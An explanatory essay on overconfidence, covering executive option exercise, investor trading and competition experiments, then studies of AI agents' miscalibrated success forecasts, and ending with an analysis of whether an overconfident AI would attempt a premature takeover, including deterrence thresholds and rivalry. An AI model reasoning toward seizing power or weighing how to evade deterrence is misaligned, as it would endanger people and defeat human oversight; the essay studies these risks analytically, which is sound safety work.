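Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate measured chief executives' confidence by how long they kept their stock options. American companies often pay executives partly in these options, which are rights, usually lasting ten years, to buy shares at the price on the day of the grant. If the price rises from $50 to $100, an executive can buy at $50, sell at $100 and invest the gain elsewhere. Most should do this early, because their jobs and much of their wealth already depend on the company. Malmendier and Tate classed executives as overconfident if they ever kept an option into its final year when the share price was at least 40% above the price at which they could buy.

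Malmendier and Tate (2007), in *Who Makes Acquisitions?*, applied this measure to 394 large American companies between 1980 and 1994. Companies whose chief executive was a late exerciser bought another company in 16% of years, compared with 11% for the rest. Over the three days around the announcement of a bid, the buyer's shares fell relative to the market by 0.90% under late exercisers and by 0.12% under other chief executives. Late exercisers' bids lost shareholders an average of $7.7 million more than other bids. These losses reflect only what investors expected of the deals, not what the deals eventually earned.

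Overconfidence can also stop a company from acting. Suppose a company is worth $100 million and has a project that would cost $20 million and return $24 million. It has no cash, so it would have to sell new shares. Investors who value it correctly would ask for about 16% of the company in return for their $20 million. The existing owners would keep 84% of a company now worth $124 million, so their stake would rise from $100 million to $104 million. But a chief executive who thinks the company is already worth $150 million expects their stake to fall to $146 million, so he turns the project down.

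In *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment*, Malmendier and Tate (2004) tested this idea on 477 companies, counting executives as overconfident if they repeatedly held on to valuable stock options. For each extra dollar of cash a company earned, investment rose by about 23 cents more under these executives than under others. With a second measure, based on holding an option into its final year, the difference was about 50 cents among the companies that depended most on selling shares. These results are consistent with overconfident executives investing freely when they have cash and holding back when they would have to issue shares.

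The evidence from acquisitions is less clear on this point. Late exercisers had about twice the odds of making an acquisition when their companies had plenty of cash, and about one and a half times the odds when they didn't. The difference between these two ratios was not statistically significant.

### What late exercise reveals

Private information seems unlikely to explain most of the pattern. An executive who keeps his options because he knows something that investors don't should profit from waiting. Malmendier and Tate compared the returns from holding options with what executives would have earned by exercising earlier and investing in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Executives who held on beat the index only 46% of the time and earned no more on average, despite taking more risk. In the acquisitions study, the executives who lost by waiting were the ones significantly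 more likely to buy other companies.

Risk tolerance is harder to rule out, because someone who doesn't mind risk may hold options longer without overrating the company. Malmendier and Tate answer that such a person would have no special reason to avoid paying with shares or to buy companies in unrelated industries, since those purchases usually spread risk. But the evidence for both habits is weak. With their main measure, the preference for paying in cash wasn't significant after they controlled for other factors. Late exercisers bought unrelated companies especially often, but the difference from purchases in their own industry wasn't significant either.

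The market's reaction is better evidence, since a taste for risk doesn't by itself explain why investors thought these deals were worse. But a risk-tolerant executive could have another fault that explains it, such as wanting to run a bigger company. In the investment study, some executives repeatedly bought more of their own company's shares during their first five years in the data, and their companies' investment also depended more on cash in later years. A taste for risk doesn't explain those purchases, because even someone indifferent to risk would have no reason to keep buying shares at what he thought was a fair price.

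The options measure is a poor guide to overprecision. *Overconfidence in Labor Markets* (2022) cites a study in which American finance chiefs gave ranges that they were 80% sure would contain the S&P 500's return over the coming year. The ranges contained it only 33% of the time. Executives who are too sure of their forecasts expect share prices to move less than prices actually do. Options are worth less when prices move less, so overprecision would give them a reason to exercise early.

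Exercising options late may also reflect generally poor judgement. Kaplan, Sørensen and Zakolyukina (2021), in *What Is CEO Overconfidence?*, used a consulting firm's four-hour interviews with job candidates, 67 of whom went on to run public companies. The nine late exercisers among them had scored lower on general ability, including analytical skill, organisation, listening and openness to criticism. An executive who misjudges when to exercise an option might also be bad at choosing acquisitions.

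Late exercisers' investment still depended more on cash after Kaplan and colleagues accounted for ability. Nine executives are too few to settle the matter, though, and the interviewers didn't rate confidence directly. The link between late exercise and investment has held in a second sample, but the claim that overconfidence causes it remains plausible but unproven.

### Innovation, and who gains from it

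Studies using the same measure have also linked overconfidence to benefits. David Hirshleifer, Angie Low and Siew Hong Teoh reported in 2012 that American companies with overconfident chief executives invested more in innovation between 1993 and 2003. These companies obtained more patents and patent citations, and innovated more for a given amount of research spending. Their share prices were also more volatile. The gain in innovation appeared only in innovative industries. Alberto Galasso and Timothy Simcoe had found a similar link in 2011, using data from 1980 to 1994, and it was stronger in more competitive industries.

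One explanation is that confidence offsets caution. An executive whose wealth is tied to one company may reject risky research that its shareholders, who can spread their money over many companies, would want. If he overrates the research's chances, he may approve it. But a greater tolerance for risk would have the same effect, so the problem with the options measure is at least as serious here as for acquisitions. Some executives may also have kept their options because they knew the research was going well, which would explain why they got more from each dollar. Malmendier and Tate's tests make inside knowledge unlikely in their own sample, but research-heavy companies in a later period could be different.

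Even if overconfidence increases innovation, the innovator may not benefit. Suppose a founder can spend $1 million on a drug that has a 10% chance of working. If it works, she gets $6 million and patients get benefits worth another $20 million. She loses $400,000 on average, so she should decline if she cares only about her own money. If she mistakenly thinks the chance is 20%, she expects to gain $200,000 and goes ahead. Her mistake is worth $1.6 million to society on average, because patients gain $2 million and she loses $400,000.

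When a company pays too much for another, its shareholders lose, but the acquired company's shareholders get the extra money. Society loses only if the companies are worth less together than they were apart, so the fall in the buyer's share price overstates the loss to society.

An executive's visible faith in the company may also help it directly. In a 2018 study cited by Kaplan and colleagues, Phua and colleagues argue that overconfident executives can attract employees and suppliers by tying their own wealth to the company. But those employees and suppliers will share the losses if the plan fails.

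### Share trading

In 2001, Brad Barber and Terrance Odean tested the prediction that investors who overrate their ability to pick shares trade too much. They used records from more than 35,000 households at an American discount broker between 1991 and 1997. The records didn't measure confidence, so they used sex as a stand-in, because earlier psychological research had found that men were more overconfident than women about finance.

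Men traded 45% more than women. Trading lowered men's annual returns by 2.65 percentage points and women's by 1.72. Much of the lost money went to brokers and dealers, so the overall loss was smaller than the investors' loss.

The returns are good evidence that these investors traded too much, but the comparison between men and women is weak evidence about confidence. Men might trade more because they enjoy it or tolerate more risk. The size of the difference also varies between studies. Danková and Servátka cite a 2009 study by Deaves and colleagues that found little evidence that sex affects trading.

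Studies that directly measured confidence partly support Barber and Odean's explanation. In 2007, Markus Glaser and Martin Weber compared questionnaire answers with the trading records of 215 online investors. Those who thought they were better investors than average traded more, but overprecision was unrelated to how much people traded. In 2009, Mark Grinblatt and Matti Keloharju combined Finnish investors' trades with psychological profiles and driving records. Overconfident investors traded more, and so did those who sought excitement, measured by speeding tickets.

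### Simulated war

A general who overrates his army may start a war he would otherwise have avoided. Dominic Johnson and colleagues tested this in 2006 with a computer game in which about 200 people led rival countries in a dispute over diamonds. Before the game, the players predicted how they would rank among all participants.

On average, participants ranked themselves too highly. Those with higher expectations were more likely to attack, and those who expected to do best tended to do worst. Men were more overconfident than women and attacked more. Testosterone was related to expectations across the whole group, but not among men or women separately, so the results don't separate its effect from other differences between the sexes.

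The researchers didn't change anyone's confidence, so it may not have caused the attacks. Someone who already planned a surprise attack might have expected to win because of that plan, or might simply have enjoyed attacking in a game where nobody dies. The results do show that confidence wasn't a sign of skill here.

### Capable people who decline to compete

These field studies reveal little about underconfidence. A rejected plan leaves no result to study, and Malmendier and Tate's method would put an underconfident executive in the same comparison group as well-calibrated ones. Laboratory contests can reveal more about the effects of underconfidence.

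In 2007, Muriel Niederle and Lise Vesterlund had 40 men and 40 women add up sets of five two-digit numbers in five-minute rounds. The first round paid everyone 50 cents for each correct answer. The second was a contest in groups of four that paid the winner $2 for each correct answer and the others nothing. For the third, each person chose between the two payment schemes. The contest paid four times as much per answer, so on average it paid better for anyone with more than a 25% chance of winning.

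Men and women did equally well at the task, but 73% of the men chose the contest and only 35% of the women did. Too few of the best women entered, and too many of the weaker men did. The flat rate paid 50 cents a problem, while the contest paid $2 a problem to winners and nothing to losers. Suppose a woman solves 15 problems and has a 60% chance of winning. She would earn $7.50 at the flat rate and an average of $18 in the contest, so staying out costs her $10.50. A man who solves 8 problems and has a 5% chance would earn $4 at the flat rate and an average of 80 cents in the contest, so entering costs him $3.20, less than a third of what the woman loses through timidity.

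Underconfidence explains only part of this timidity. About 75% of the men thought they had come first in their group in the earlier contest, compared with 43% of the women. Only a quarter of people can come first in groups of four, barring ties, so both sexes were overconfident on average, though women less so. More women thought they had won than chose to compete, so some who thought they had won must have declined.

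Niederle and Vesterlund then estimated how much of the difference came from beliefs. Among people who performed equally well, women were about 38 percentage points less likely than men to choose the contest. The gap fell to about 28 points among people who also had similar beliefs about their rank, so beliefs explained roughly a quarter of it. To account for attitudes to risk and feedback, they also let people enter their first-round score in a contest without having to compete again. Controlling for this choice left a gap of about 16 points, which they attributed mainly to men liking competition more.

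Later work has challenged that division. If a question measures confidence imprecisely, controlling for people's answers removes only part of the effect of confidence. Suppose confidence explains the whole difference between men and women, but half of the variation in answers is noise. Controlling for the answers would remove only half of the difference, and the rest would look like a taste for competition. Ben Gillen, Erik Snowberg and Leeat Yariv used several measures of confidence and risk attitudes with students at the California Institute of Technology, and reported in 2019 that the unexplained difference was no longer significant. In 2022, Roel van Veldhuizen used an experiment designed to separate the three causes and found that confidence and risk attitudes together could explain the whole difference.

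Many experiments, but not all, have found that women choose contests less often than men. Danková and Servátka note that Price (2011) failed to replicate the result with a seemingly identical design, and they found no difference between men and women in their own experiment, which used an adding task. Sex is therefore a poor predictor of whether someone will underrate themselves or decline to compete. An organisation that promotes the winners of voluntary contests may still overlook capable people of either sex. It could instead consider everyone whose work is good enough, unless they opt out.

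## How AI agents judge their chances and act on them

Language models are easier to study than executives and investors, whose confidence researchers have to infer from behaviour and whose rejected plans rarely have a known outcome. A researcher can ask a model to estimate its chance of success just before it decides, and can offer it tasks whose outcomes she already knows, so she knows how it would have done on the ones it declines. Most of these experiments use programming tasks, because automatic tests can check whether the code works.

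### Forecasts before starting a task

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models on 1,140 short Python tasks. Each model estimated its chance of solving each task in one attempt, and separately tried to solve it. The researchers turned off the models' hidden reasoning, because a model that reasoned first might solve the task before estimating its chance. The prompt warned that failing after predicting success would be "a very costly mistake".

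Every model overestimated its success rate. Most did better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve, but more capable models were generally no better at this and no less overconfident. The Claude family was an exception. As its models became more capable, their overconfidence fell steadily and they seemed to get better at predicting which tasks they would solve, though most were still worse at this than several Llama and GPT models.

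Models also seem to adjust too little for difficulty. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to estimate their chances of success on tasks that involve typing commands into a terminal. GLM-5.2, the best calibrated, overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points on one set of tasks and 15 on a harder set. Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model, overestimated its rate by 38 and 41 points. All the models lowered their forecasts for the harder set, but their success rates fell by more. People also tend to be more overconfident on harder tasks, a pattern called the hard-easy effect.

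### Nine contracts

In a second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine contracts, one at a time, to write a Python function. A correct function earned $1 and an incorrect one lost $1, so a contract was worth accepting if the chance of success was above 50%. Before each decision, the model could see the earlier contracts, its decisions and the results of any contracts it had accepted. The researchers also told it in the prompt that accepting a contract and failing was a sign of overconfidence.

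The researchers drew the tasks from 271 that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed, adjusting the selection slightly for two models that came out later. They ran 512 series, one for each possible order of solvable and unsolvable tasks, so each contract had an even chance of being solvable whatever had come before. A model that accepted every contract or declined every contract would make nothing on average. A model that always chose correctly would make an average of 50 cents per contract.

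GPT-4.1 stayed highly confident, kept accepting most contracts and roughly broke even throughout. Claude Sonnet 3.5 also began by accepting too many, but by the fifth contract it was accepting about half, and its profit rose, even though its forecasts had fallen only a little and it had become no better at telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones.

A model can earn more this way just by becoming choosier. Suppose a model is offered twenty contracts, ten of them solvable. It gives itself a 95% chance on six of the solvable contracts and two of the unsolvable ones, and a 75% chance on the other twelve. All of its forecasts are above 50%, so it accepts every contract, wins ten, loses ten and breaks even. If it accepts only the contracts it rates at 95%, it wins six, loses two and makes $4. Its forecasts haven't changed, so its AUROC is still 0.70.

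The model could reach the same result by correcting its forecasts. Only 75% of the contracts it rates at 95% are solvable, and only 33% of those it rates at 75%. If it used the corrected figures, it would accept the same eight contracts at the ordinary 50% threshold. To make more than $4, it would have to get better at telling solvable contracts from unsolvable ones.

The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the ninth contract, again mainly because they accepted fewer contracts. Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models, although it was larger. Every model was still overconfident on the ninth contract, with an average forecast of success above 50%, even though half of the tasks it had seen were impossible for it.

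### Decisions that fit the forecasts

The models could have lost money because their forecasts were too high or because they ignored their forecasts when deciding. To find out which, Barkan and colleagues grouped each model's decisions by how much money it had made so far. For each group, they found the forecast cut-off that best separated accepted contracts from declined ones. These cut-offs correctly predicted nearly all the decisions. The models therefore acted consistently on their forecasts, and lost money mainly because the forecasts were too high.

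A cut-off also shows how a model weighs gains against losses. If a model accepts contracts only above 60%, it must be treating a lost dollar as 1.5 times as important as a gained one, because 0.6 × 1 equals 0.4 × 1.5. All the models had cut-offs above 50%, which implies risk aversion. This risk aversion partly offset their overconfidence, and it helps explain why Sonnet 3.5 became so much choosier after a small fall in confidence. A model with a cut-off of 80%, for example, would start refusing contracts it used to accept if its forecasts fell from 85% to 75%.

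But a high cut-off can have causes other than a dislike of risk. The prompt told the models to decline any contract they weren't confident about, which could have raised the cut-off by itself. A model might also have learned from its failures that its 80% forecasts were unreliable and raised its cut-off instead of lowering the forecasts.

Barkan and colleagues also report that the decisions fit an agent that maximises expected utility and always prefers more money to less. This adds little, because any set of cut-offs between 0 and 100% would fit. The consistent cut-offs are stronger evidence, but the model stated its forecast and then its decision in the same short reply, which may have encouraged it to make the two agree.

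### Forecasts during and after a task

Barkan and colleagues then gave ten models 499 longer tasks from SWE-Bench Verified. In each task, the model had to fix a reported problem in an existing software project, using up to 70 commands. After every command, it estimated its chance of eventually succeeding.

Most models' forecasts did not improve as they got to know each task, though the researchers had expected them to. All ten models were overconfident. Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident as it worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became much less overconfident. The Sonnet models' confidence at first rose faster on tasks they went on to solve, which improved their discrimination. Later it also rose on tasks they went on to fail, and their discrimination fell below its starting level. Several of them did significantly better when they reviewed their work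 after submitting it. Models that could reason at length before answering did no better than the others.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) used 100 harder tasks of the same kind, from SWE-bench Pro. One copy of a model attempted each task, and a second copy estimated the first copy's chance of success. Before the work began, the second copy could read the project's files but not run code. During the work, it read what the first copy had done so far. Afterwards, it reviewed the finished patch (the proposed change to the code). The table shows the average estimates, including those from a version of the review in which the researchers asked the model to look for bugs.

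| Model | Actual success | Before | A quarter through | Halfway | Three-quarters through | Finished patch | Finished patch, looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% | 47% |

All of these averages were too high except Claude's average of 17% at the three-quarters point, which was 10 percentage points too low. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed attempts were 70% or more, while only 11% of the estimates for successful attempts were below 30%.

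A hundred tasks are enough to show overconfidence this large, but too few to measure precisely how well the models' estimates separate successes from failures. Claude's estimates before the work had an AUROC of 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.78), so they could have been anywhere from useless to fairly good. Its estimates for the finished patch had an AUROC of 0.55 (0.42 to 0.67). All three models separated successes from failures slightly better before the work than after it, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

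Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch may distract a model from how hard the task is. In one example, a model had to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before starting, it estimated a 45% chance of success because it would have to guess the exact name of an option. After seeing a patch that looked sensible, it estimated 82%, but the patch failed.

### Why confidence rose in one study and fell in the other

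During the work, confidence rose for the Claude Sonnet models in the first study and fell for Claude Opus 4.5 in the second. The studies tested different Claude models, but confidence also fell for GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini 3 Pro, so Kaddour and colleagues' test setup probably explains at least some of the fall.

Barkan and colleagues had the model doing the work estimate its own chances, while Kaddour and colleagues had another copy judge the work from outside. Barkan and colleagues told the model that it had more commands than it strictly needed, then asked how likely it was to succeed with those remaining. Kaddour and colleagues told the second copy to consider whether the approach was sound and whether there were signs of confusion, which encourages it to look for problems. Their tasks were also hard enough that the models failed most of them.

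The averages also cover different stages of the work. When a model in the first study submitted its work early, the researchers carried its last estimate forward to the later steps, so the late averages include finished attempts. In the second study, the three-quarters point always comes before the end. This difference could matter a great deal, because Claude's average estimate rose from 17% at that point to 61% for the finished patch.

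Neither study changed these features one at a time. Researchers could start by asking the working model and a second copy of it the same question about the same attempts.

Claude's confidence fell by an average of 46 percentage points in attempts that succeeded and 38 in attempts that failed, so a drop in confidence did not help identify failures. A user who stopped every attempt once confidence fell below some level would have stopped many that were going to succeed.

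The early part of an attempt may contain little evidence about how it will end. *Continue or Restart?* (2026) compared successful and failed attempts at the same coding tasks. Even a neural network trained to tell the two apart did no better than chance (an AUROC of 0.50) when it saw only the first 20,000 tokens (words or parts of words). By the end of an attempt, the amount of the known correct fix it had covered predicted success with an AUROC of 0.62, but a working agent has no access to that measure.

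### Asking the model to find bugs

Kaddour and colleagues tried to reduce overconfidence by telling the model reviewing a finished patch to look for problems before estimating its chance of success, instead of asking whether the patch was correct. In one case, the ordinary reviewer judged a one-line addition sensible and gave a patch that later failed an 85% chance of success. The bug-finding reviewer found that another part of the program would leave out the new information, and gave the patch a 25% chance.

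A useful warning should lower confidence more for patches that fail than for patches that work. With Gemini, the new prompt lowered estimates by 18 percentage points for patches that failed and by 5 for those that worked. With Claude, the drops were 16 and 8 points. Neither difference was statistically significant, but both were in the right direction.

With GPT-5.2-Codex, estimates fell by 12 points for patches that failed and 11 for those that worked, so the model was no better at telling good patches from bad ones. A user could have got almost the same result by subtracting 12 points from every estimate in an ordinary review, which cost 23 cents per task, compared with 52 cents for the longer, bug-finding review.

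The researchers greatly improved GPT's calibration by adjusting its ordinary estimates with Platt scaling, which uses known results to fit a curve from stated chances to actual success rates. The average gap between the two fell to about 1 percentage point, compared with 30 for the bug-finding prompt. But recalibration doesn't help the model tell good patches from bad ones.

### Newer models

No one appears to have repeated the contract experiment on models released since spring 2026, but other tests of those models show that overconfidence persists. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) tested fourteen models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, on 26 long engineering tasks, such as designing an electric aircraft or making a database faster. The models could use the examples and data provided to develop their solutions, which were then scored from 0 to 100 on hidden cases.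 The researchers then asked each model to forecast its score from the log of its work.

All fourteen models overestimated their scores, by 21 points on average. They were also too sure of their estimates. Each model gave ranges that it was 80% sure would contain the score, but only 55% of the ranges did. The score was below the range in 44% of attempts and almost never above it.

The models were better at comparing versions of their own work. On average, the version a model submitted scored less than 2 points below the best one it had produced in that attempt. A model could therefore pick a good version and still badly misjudge whether it was good enough to use.

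The main problem was that solutions scored an average of 18 points lower on the hidden cases than on the cases provided, while the models predicted a drop of only 5.5 points. In one task, detecting faults in machine bearings, every solution scored perfectly on the data provided, but the average score was roughly 70 points lower on machines not in that data.

More checking didn't help much, because the models usually checked their work against cases like the ones they already had. In about half of the attempts, the model mentioned that its solution might not work on new cases, but its forecast was just as inflated as in the other attempts. The researchers also gave models an extra hour on two tasks, with or without an instruction to keep only changes that did better on the cases provided. Models that got the instruction were more cautious, resubmitting their original work 18% of the time instead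 of 3%, but their scores were no better.

The 21-point figure probably overstates how overconfident these models would be in ordinary engineering. Cole and colleagues rejected tasks on which a leading model did well, and people and models both tend to be more overconfident on hard tasks.

Models can also be too pessimistic. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, asked three models how long each of 222 tasks would take them, then timed them doing the tasks without a deadline. GPT-5.6 Sol overestimated the time in 83% of cases, typically by a factor of about three. GPT-6 Astra overestimated it in 66% of cases and Claude Fable 5.1 in 63%. The thesis students, by contrast, underestimated how long they would take. GPT-6 Astra was usually too pessimistic about its speed, even though it was too optimistic about its scores in the other study. An agent that expects a job to take three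 times as long as it does may turn down work it has time to finish.

### Giving the agent better odds

A user can correct an agent's forecasts with its past results, but the agent may not be the best judge of what those results mean. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models predicted their own behaviour from a record of their past behaviour, and another model given the same record predicted it better, with a correlation of 0.28 compared with 0.19. The study covered behaviour in general, not success at tasks, but it suggests that a model's record can be more informative than any special insight it has into itself.

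Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Act*, use past results to help an agent decide when to check. Their method has three steps:

1. Estimate the relevant chances from past results.
2. Put those chances in the agent's prompt, along with what each check costs.
3. Let the agent work out whether to check again or act.

They first tested whether a small model, Qwen3-8B, could do the third step. The model had to find a prize in one of three boxes. It could look inside boxes before choosing, but each look reduced the prize by a known fraction. Suppose the boxes have a 70%, 20% and 10% chance of holding the prize. If each look halves the prize, the model should choose the first box immediately, which earns 70% of the prize on average. If each look takes off only 10%, looking first is better and earns about 87% on average.

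The model followed the researchers' reference policy in 94% of cases when the prompt included the chances, and in 23% when it didn't. With its hidden reasoning turned off, the model followed the policy only 20% of the time, even when the prompt included the chances.

In practice, the chances have to be estimated. In the next test, the model answered factual questions and could look up information first, but doing so multiplied its reward for a correct answer by a factor between 0.10 and 0.65. When it always looked things up, it was right about 58% of the time. With a factor of 0.5, looking things up was worth about 29% of the full reward on average, so the model should have answered from memory whenever its chance of being right without looking was above 29%.

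The model's stated confidence was a poor guide to its chance of success, with an average calibration error of 62 percentage points. Ding and colleagues corrected it with isotonic regression, which replaces each confidence level with the model's success rate on earlier questions where it was about that confident. The method never gives a higher confidence level a lower corrected figure. This reduced the error to 3 points. They then gave the model the corrected figure for each question.

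| Method | Looked up | Correct | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never look up | 0% | 23% | 0.226 |
| Always look up | 100% | 58% | 0.213 |
| Model decides | 61% | 50% | 0.283 |
| Model decides with corrected chances | 65% | 51% | 0.293 |

The corrected chances increased the reward by only about 3.5%. Most of the benefit came from letting the model decide whether to look things up. But having them did make its choices more sensible, because it looked things up more often when the penalty for doing so was smaller.

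The third row also qualifies the finding that models act on their stated forecasts. The model looked something up for 61% of questions, although one this overconfident should rarely have done so. Ding and colleagues found that it tended to answer from memory if it could produce a plausible answer, and seldom estimated its certainty as a number. Forecasts and decisions may therefore have matched closely in the contract experiment partly because the models were asked for a forecast first.

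In the last test, which was about uncertainty in the agent's surroundings, the model had to write code to read a data file without knowing its format. It could test features of the format first or run the code to see whether it worked, and each action carried a penalty that reduced the reward. A small program estimated the likely format from the file's name. Ordinary training by trial and error produced a model that always tested first, regardless of how the penalty for testing compared with the penalty for running the code. A model that also had the estimates during training changed its approach as the penalties changed. It earned an average reward of 0.268 instead of 0.259, although it got slightly fewer answers right.

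### Training that rewards accurate confidence

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an agent no reason to forecast its own success accurately. If success earns 1 and failure earns 0, the agent gets the same reward whether it predicted a 40% or 99% chance of success. Mehul Damani and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2025. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) describes their method as adding a reward for the accuracy of the model's confidence in a single answer, measured with the Brier score. In Hathidara's version, this reward is 1 minus the Brier score, so the agent earns the most on average by stating the chance it believes.

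The accuracy reward shouldn't count for so much that an agent gains by failing on purpose. Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of solving a task, and accuracy counts three times as much as success. Trying and honestly saying 20% earns an average of 0.2 for success and 3 × 0.84 for accuracy, or 2.72 in total. Failing on purpose and saying 0% earns 3. If accuracy and success count equally, trying earns 1.04 and failing on purpose earns 1.

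Hathidara applied the idea to tasks with many steps. At every step, the agent states its chance of eventually succeeding, and the reward compares each estimate with how the attempt ends. The agent, a small model called Qwen2.5-7B, worked on simulated household tasks, text adventures and online shopping. On recorded attempts, training raised its AUROC from about 0.5 to between 0.68 and 0.85.

Some of that improvement may reflect how far along each attempt was. Failed attempts probably run longer, so a late step is a sign of failure. A formula that used only the step number and the length of the model's output did better than the trained model's confidence on two of the three kinds of task. After allowing for both factors, the trained model's AUROC was between 0.63 and 0.81, compared with about 0.5 for the untrained one, so training had taught it something beyond those two factors.

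Six different accuracy rewards produced similar AUROCs on the shopping tasks, but one of them rewarded exaggeration. It penalised the distance between the stated chance and the outcome instead of the squared distance, so an agent with a 60% chance of success does best by saying 100%. AUROC doesn't measure this kind of exaggeration because it depends only on ranking.

Hathidara also trained the agent while it did the household tasks. Its average calibration error fell from 42 percentage points to less than 12, and it solved about as many tasks as before. From the first step, its confidence indicated which tasks it was likely to fail. Its confidence was much less useful for distinguishing successful from failed attempts at the same task, which fits the near-chance results in *Continue or Restart?*. Hathidara used a small model and one training run for each reward, so larger agents may respond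 differently. A forecast like this could help a user decide which tasks to give the agent, but a drop in confidence partway through an attempt would not by itself be much reason to stop it.

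## Whether an overconfident AI would try to seize power too early

The overconfidence that leads an AI agent to waste some time and money trying to fix a bug might lead a far more capable agent to try to take control from people before it could succeed. No experiment has measured how likely this is. The argument concerns AI systems that may exist in future, and it depends on assumptions about what they would want and how well they would judge their own abilities.

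### Why the first attempt might come too early

*Will an Overconfident AGI Mistakenly Expect to Conquer the World* (2023) describes a future with several leading AGIs (artificial general intelligences), each smarter than any single person in most respects. Progress has been gradual, so none of them is far ahead. They are about as willing to take risks as people are, but vary widely in how well they judge their own abilities. An AI that wrongly believes it can take over the world will then probably appear before one that can, and if its goals give it a reason to try, it will also act first. Given these assumptions, the author's gut reaction was that something like this has more than a 10% chance of happening.

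The same selection effect drives the unilateralist's curse, in which a group acts as soon as its most optimistic member decides to. Suppose every AI has a 20% chance of succeeding and would try if it put its chance above 60%. Suppose also that their estimates are right on average, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Each AI then has about a 2% chance of wrongly deciding to try. The chance that at least one does is 11% with five AIs, 68% with fifty, and close to 100% with five hundred. If the standard deviation were 10 points, the chance would be about 2% even with five hundred. Copies of one model would tend to make the same mistake, so a thousand copies would raise the chance much less than a thousand different AIs would.

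Misjudging its chance of success also affects when an AI tries to seize power. Suppose an AI will try once it believes its chance is 60%, and its real chance rises as it improves. If it is calibrated, it waits until its real chance is 60%. If it overrates its chance by 30 points, it tries at 30% and probably fails. If it underrates its chance by 30 points, it waits until 90%, which gives people more time to discover its goals but makes the eventual attempt more likely to succeed.

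### Whether a capable AI could be so wrong

One commenter on the post doubted that a very intelligent AI could badly misjudge its chances of seizing power. The commenter argued that training should weed out poorly calibrated AIs, for example because they would lose money on the stock market. The post's author expects AIs to be well calibrated about things they can easily test, such as how to influence public opinion, but less so about war, where they would have few ways to test their ideas about cause and effect.

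Current AI agents overestimate their success even at programming, where results are easy to check, so training hasn't yet removed their overconfidence. Researchers can correct those forecasts using past results, but an AI planning a takeover would have no comparable record. It could note that everyone who has tried to conquer the world has failed, but it might decide that human conquerors are the wrong comparison for an AI.

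The commenter thought it more likely that an AI would know its chances were poor and try anyway, because it didn't mind the risk. Better calibration wouldn't stop an AI like that.

Rivalry could also push a well-calibrated AI to act early. Suppose an AI set on taking over has a 30% chance of succeeding now and would have an 80% chance in a year, but a rival with different goals might take over first. If losing to the rival is as bad for the AI as failing, it should wait only if the rival has less than a 62.5% chance of taking over in that year. An AI that overestimates its rivals could therefore act too early even if it judges its own abilities correctly.

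Another commenter suggested that AIs might avoid this race if they all held back, on the understanding that whichever eventually gained control would respect the others' goals. The post's author replied that AIs would probably find this kind of cooperation harder to develop than good calibration.

### Whether a failed attempt would be a useful warning

A failed attempt to seize power might alert people to the danger. But the post also lists worse outcomes, in which the attempt sets progress back by a century, kills so many people that another primate species builds the next AGI, or leaves the Earth lifeless. An AI that overrated its ability to run power stations and chip factories might defeat humanity and then break down. Some people argue that an AI couldn't take over because it needs humans to supply its electricity and computer chips, but that need deters only an AI that recognises it.

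In an online discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs*, a proposal for making AIs more cautious, one commenter argued that takeover attempts with very little chance of success might help humanity by showing people the danger. Elliott Thornley, who wrote the proposal with William MacAskill, replied that an AI wouldn't try unless it had some real chance, perhaps more than 1%. He added that an attempt would probably have to get quite far to convince people, and that such an attempt would have an even higher chance of success. Even then, he said, people might dismiss the failure as one company's mistake or an AI behaving oddly. The commenter agreed this was possible but still expected people to take a failed takeover more seriously than complex evidence from a laboratory.

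Overconfidence helps the commenter's case, because an AI decides whether to try based on what it believes its chance of success is. If it overestimates that chance tenfold and is willing to try at 1%, it will try when the real risk of a takeover is only 0.1%. But a failed attempt can still kill many people. The most useful warning would be unmistakable and do little damage, but an attempt that gets far enough to be unmistakable is more likely to do serious damage, so it would be unwise to rely on getting a warning this way.

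### What changes if the AI misjudges its chances

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith analyses an AI's decision whether to seize power by comparing its best way of doing so with its best peaceful option. The choice depends on how much the AI would value the power, how much it objects to what it would have to do to gain that power, how likely it thinks success is, how bad failure would be, and how good the peaceful option is. He assumes that the AI chooses rationally and is reasonably well calibrated, but accepts that these assumptions can be relaxed.

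One of his examples is an employee deciding whether to steal from her company. Suppose keeping her job is worth 60 to her, a successful theft is worth 100 and getting caught is worth −100. She will steal if she thinks her chance of getting away with it is above 80%, according to the formula for the success threshold. If her real chance is 30%, she stays honest when she knows it, but if she believes her chance is 95%, she steals and probably gets caught.

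High confidence makes threats less effective, because she sees only a 5% chance of being caught and punished. The company could deter her by making getting caught more than seven times as bad, or by making her job worth slightly more than 90 to her. If she objected to stealing so strongly that a successful theft was worth only 50 to her, she would keep her job even if she was certain of getting away with it.

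Carlsmith thinks classic arguments about AI risk focus on an AI so powerful that it could take over easily and in many ways. Such an AI hardly needs to consider failure, and it can probably find a way to take over that it doesn't object to. An overconfident AI might also disregard the chance of failure, but without the power that would justify doing so. Making a takeover harder deters an AI only if the AI notices the difficulty, though it still makes an attempt more likely to fail.

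Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, assumes that every takeover attempt succeeds, so the AI cannot misjudge its chances. In one example, an AI values each future step 1% less than the one before, and people have a 1% chance of shutting it down at each step. Cooperating is worth about 50 steps of reward to the AI, and taking over is worth about 99, minus what it loses in the conflict.

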